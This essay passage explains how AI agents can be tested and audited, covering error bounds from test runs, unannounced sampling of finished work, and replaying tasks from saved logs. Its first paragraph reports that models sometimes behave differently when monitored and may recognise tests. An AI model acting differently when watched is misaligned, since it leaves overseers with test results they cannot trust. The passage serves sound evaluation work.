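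The most important difference is that agents may respond to being watched. A speech recogniser makes the same errors whether or not anyone plans to check the transcript. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. If an agent can recognise a test, 300 test runs without an error put an upper bound of 1% on its error rate in tests, but that bound may not hold in ordinary use.

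Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling real work after the agent has finished it, so that the agent cannot tell which tasks they will check. But they will find some errors only after the harm is done, and they will need access to customers' private data. An agent that expects checks on everything might also behave better than one that expects none, so the audit would not predict how it would behave if the checks stopped.

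In other ways, agents are easier to study than cars. Their tool logs record what they did. Investigators of a car crash can replay the sensor data, but the recording can't show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. A developer who has saved an agent's starting files and settings can run the same task a hundred times, then change one instruction and run it a hundred more. Comparing the results could show whether the instruction caused the failure, if the agent behaves in the test environment as it did in use.
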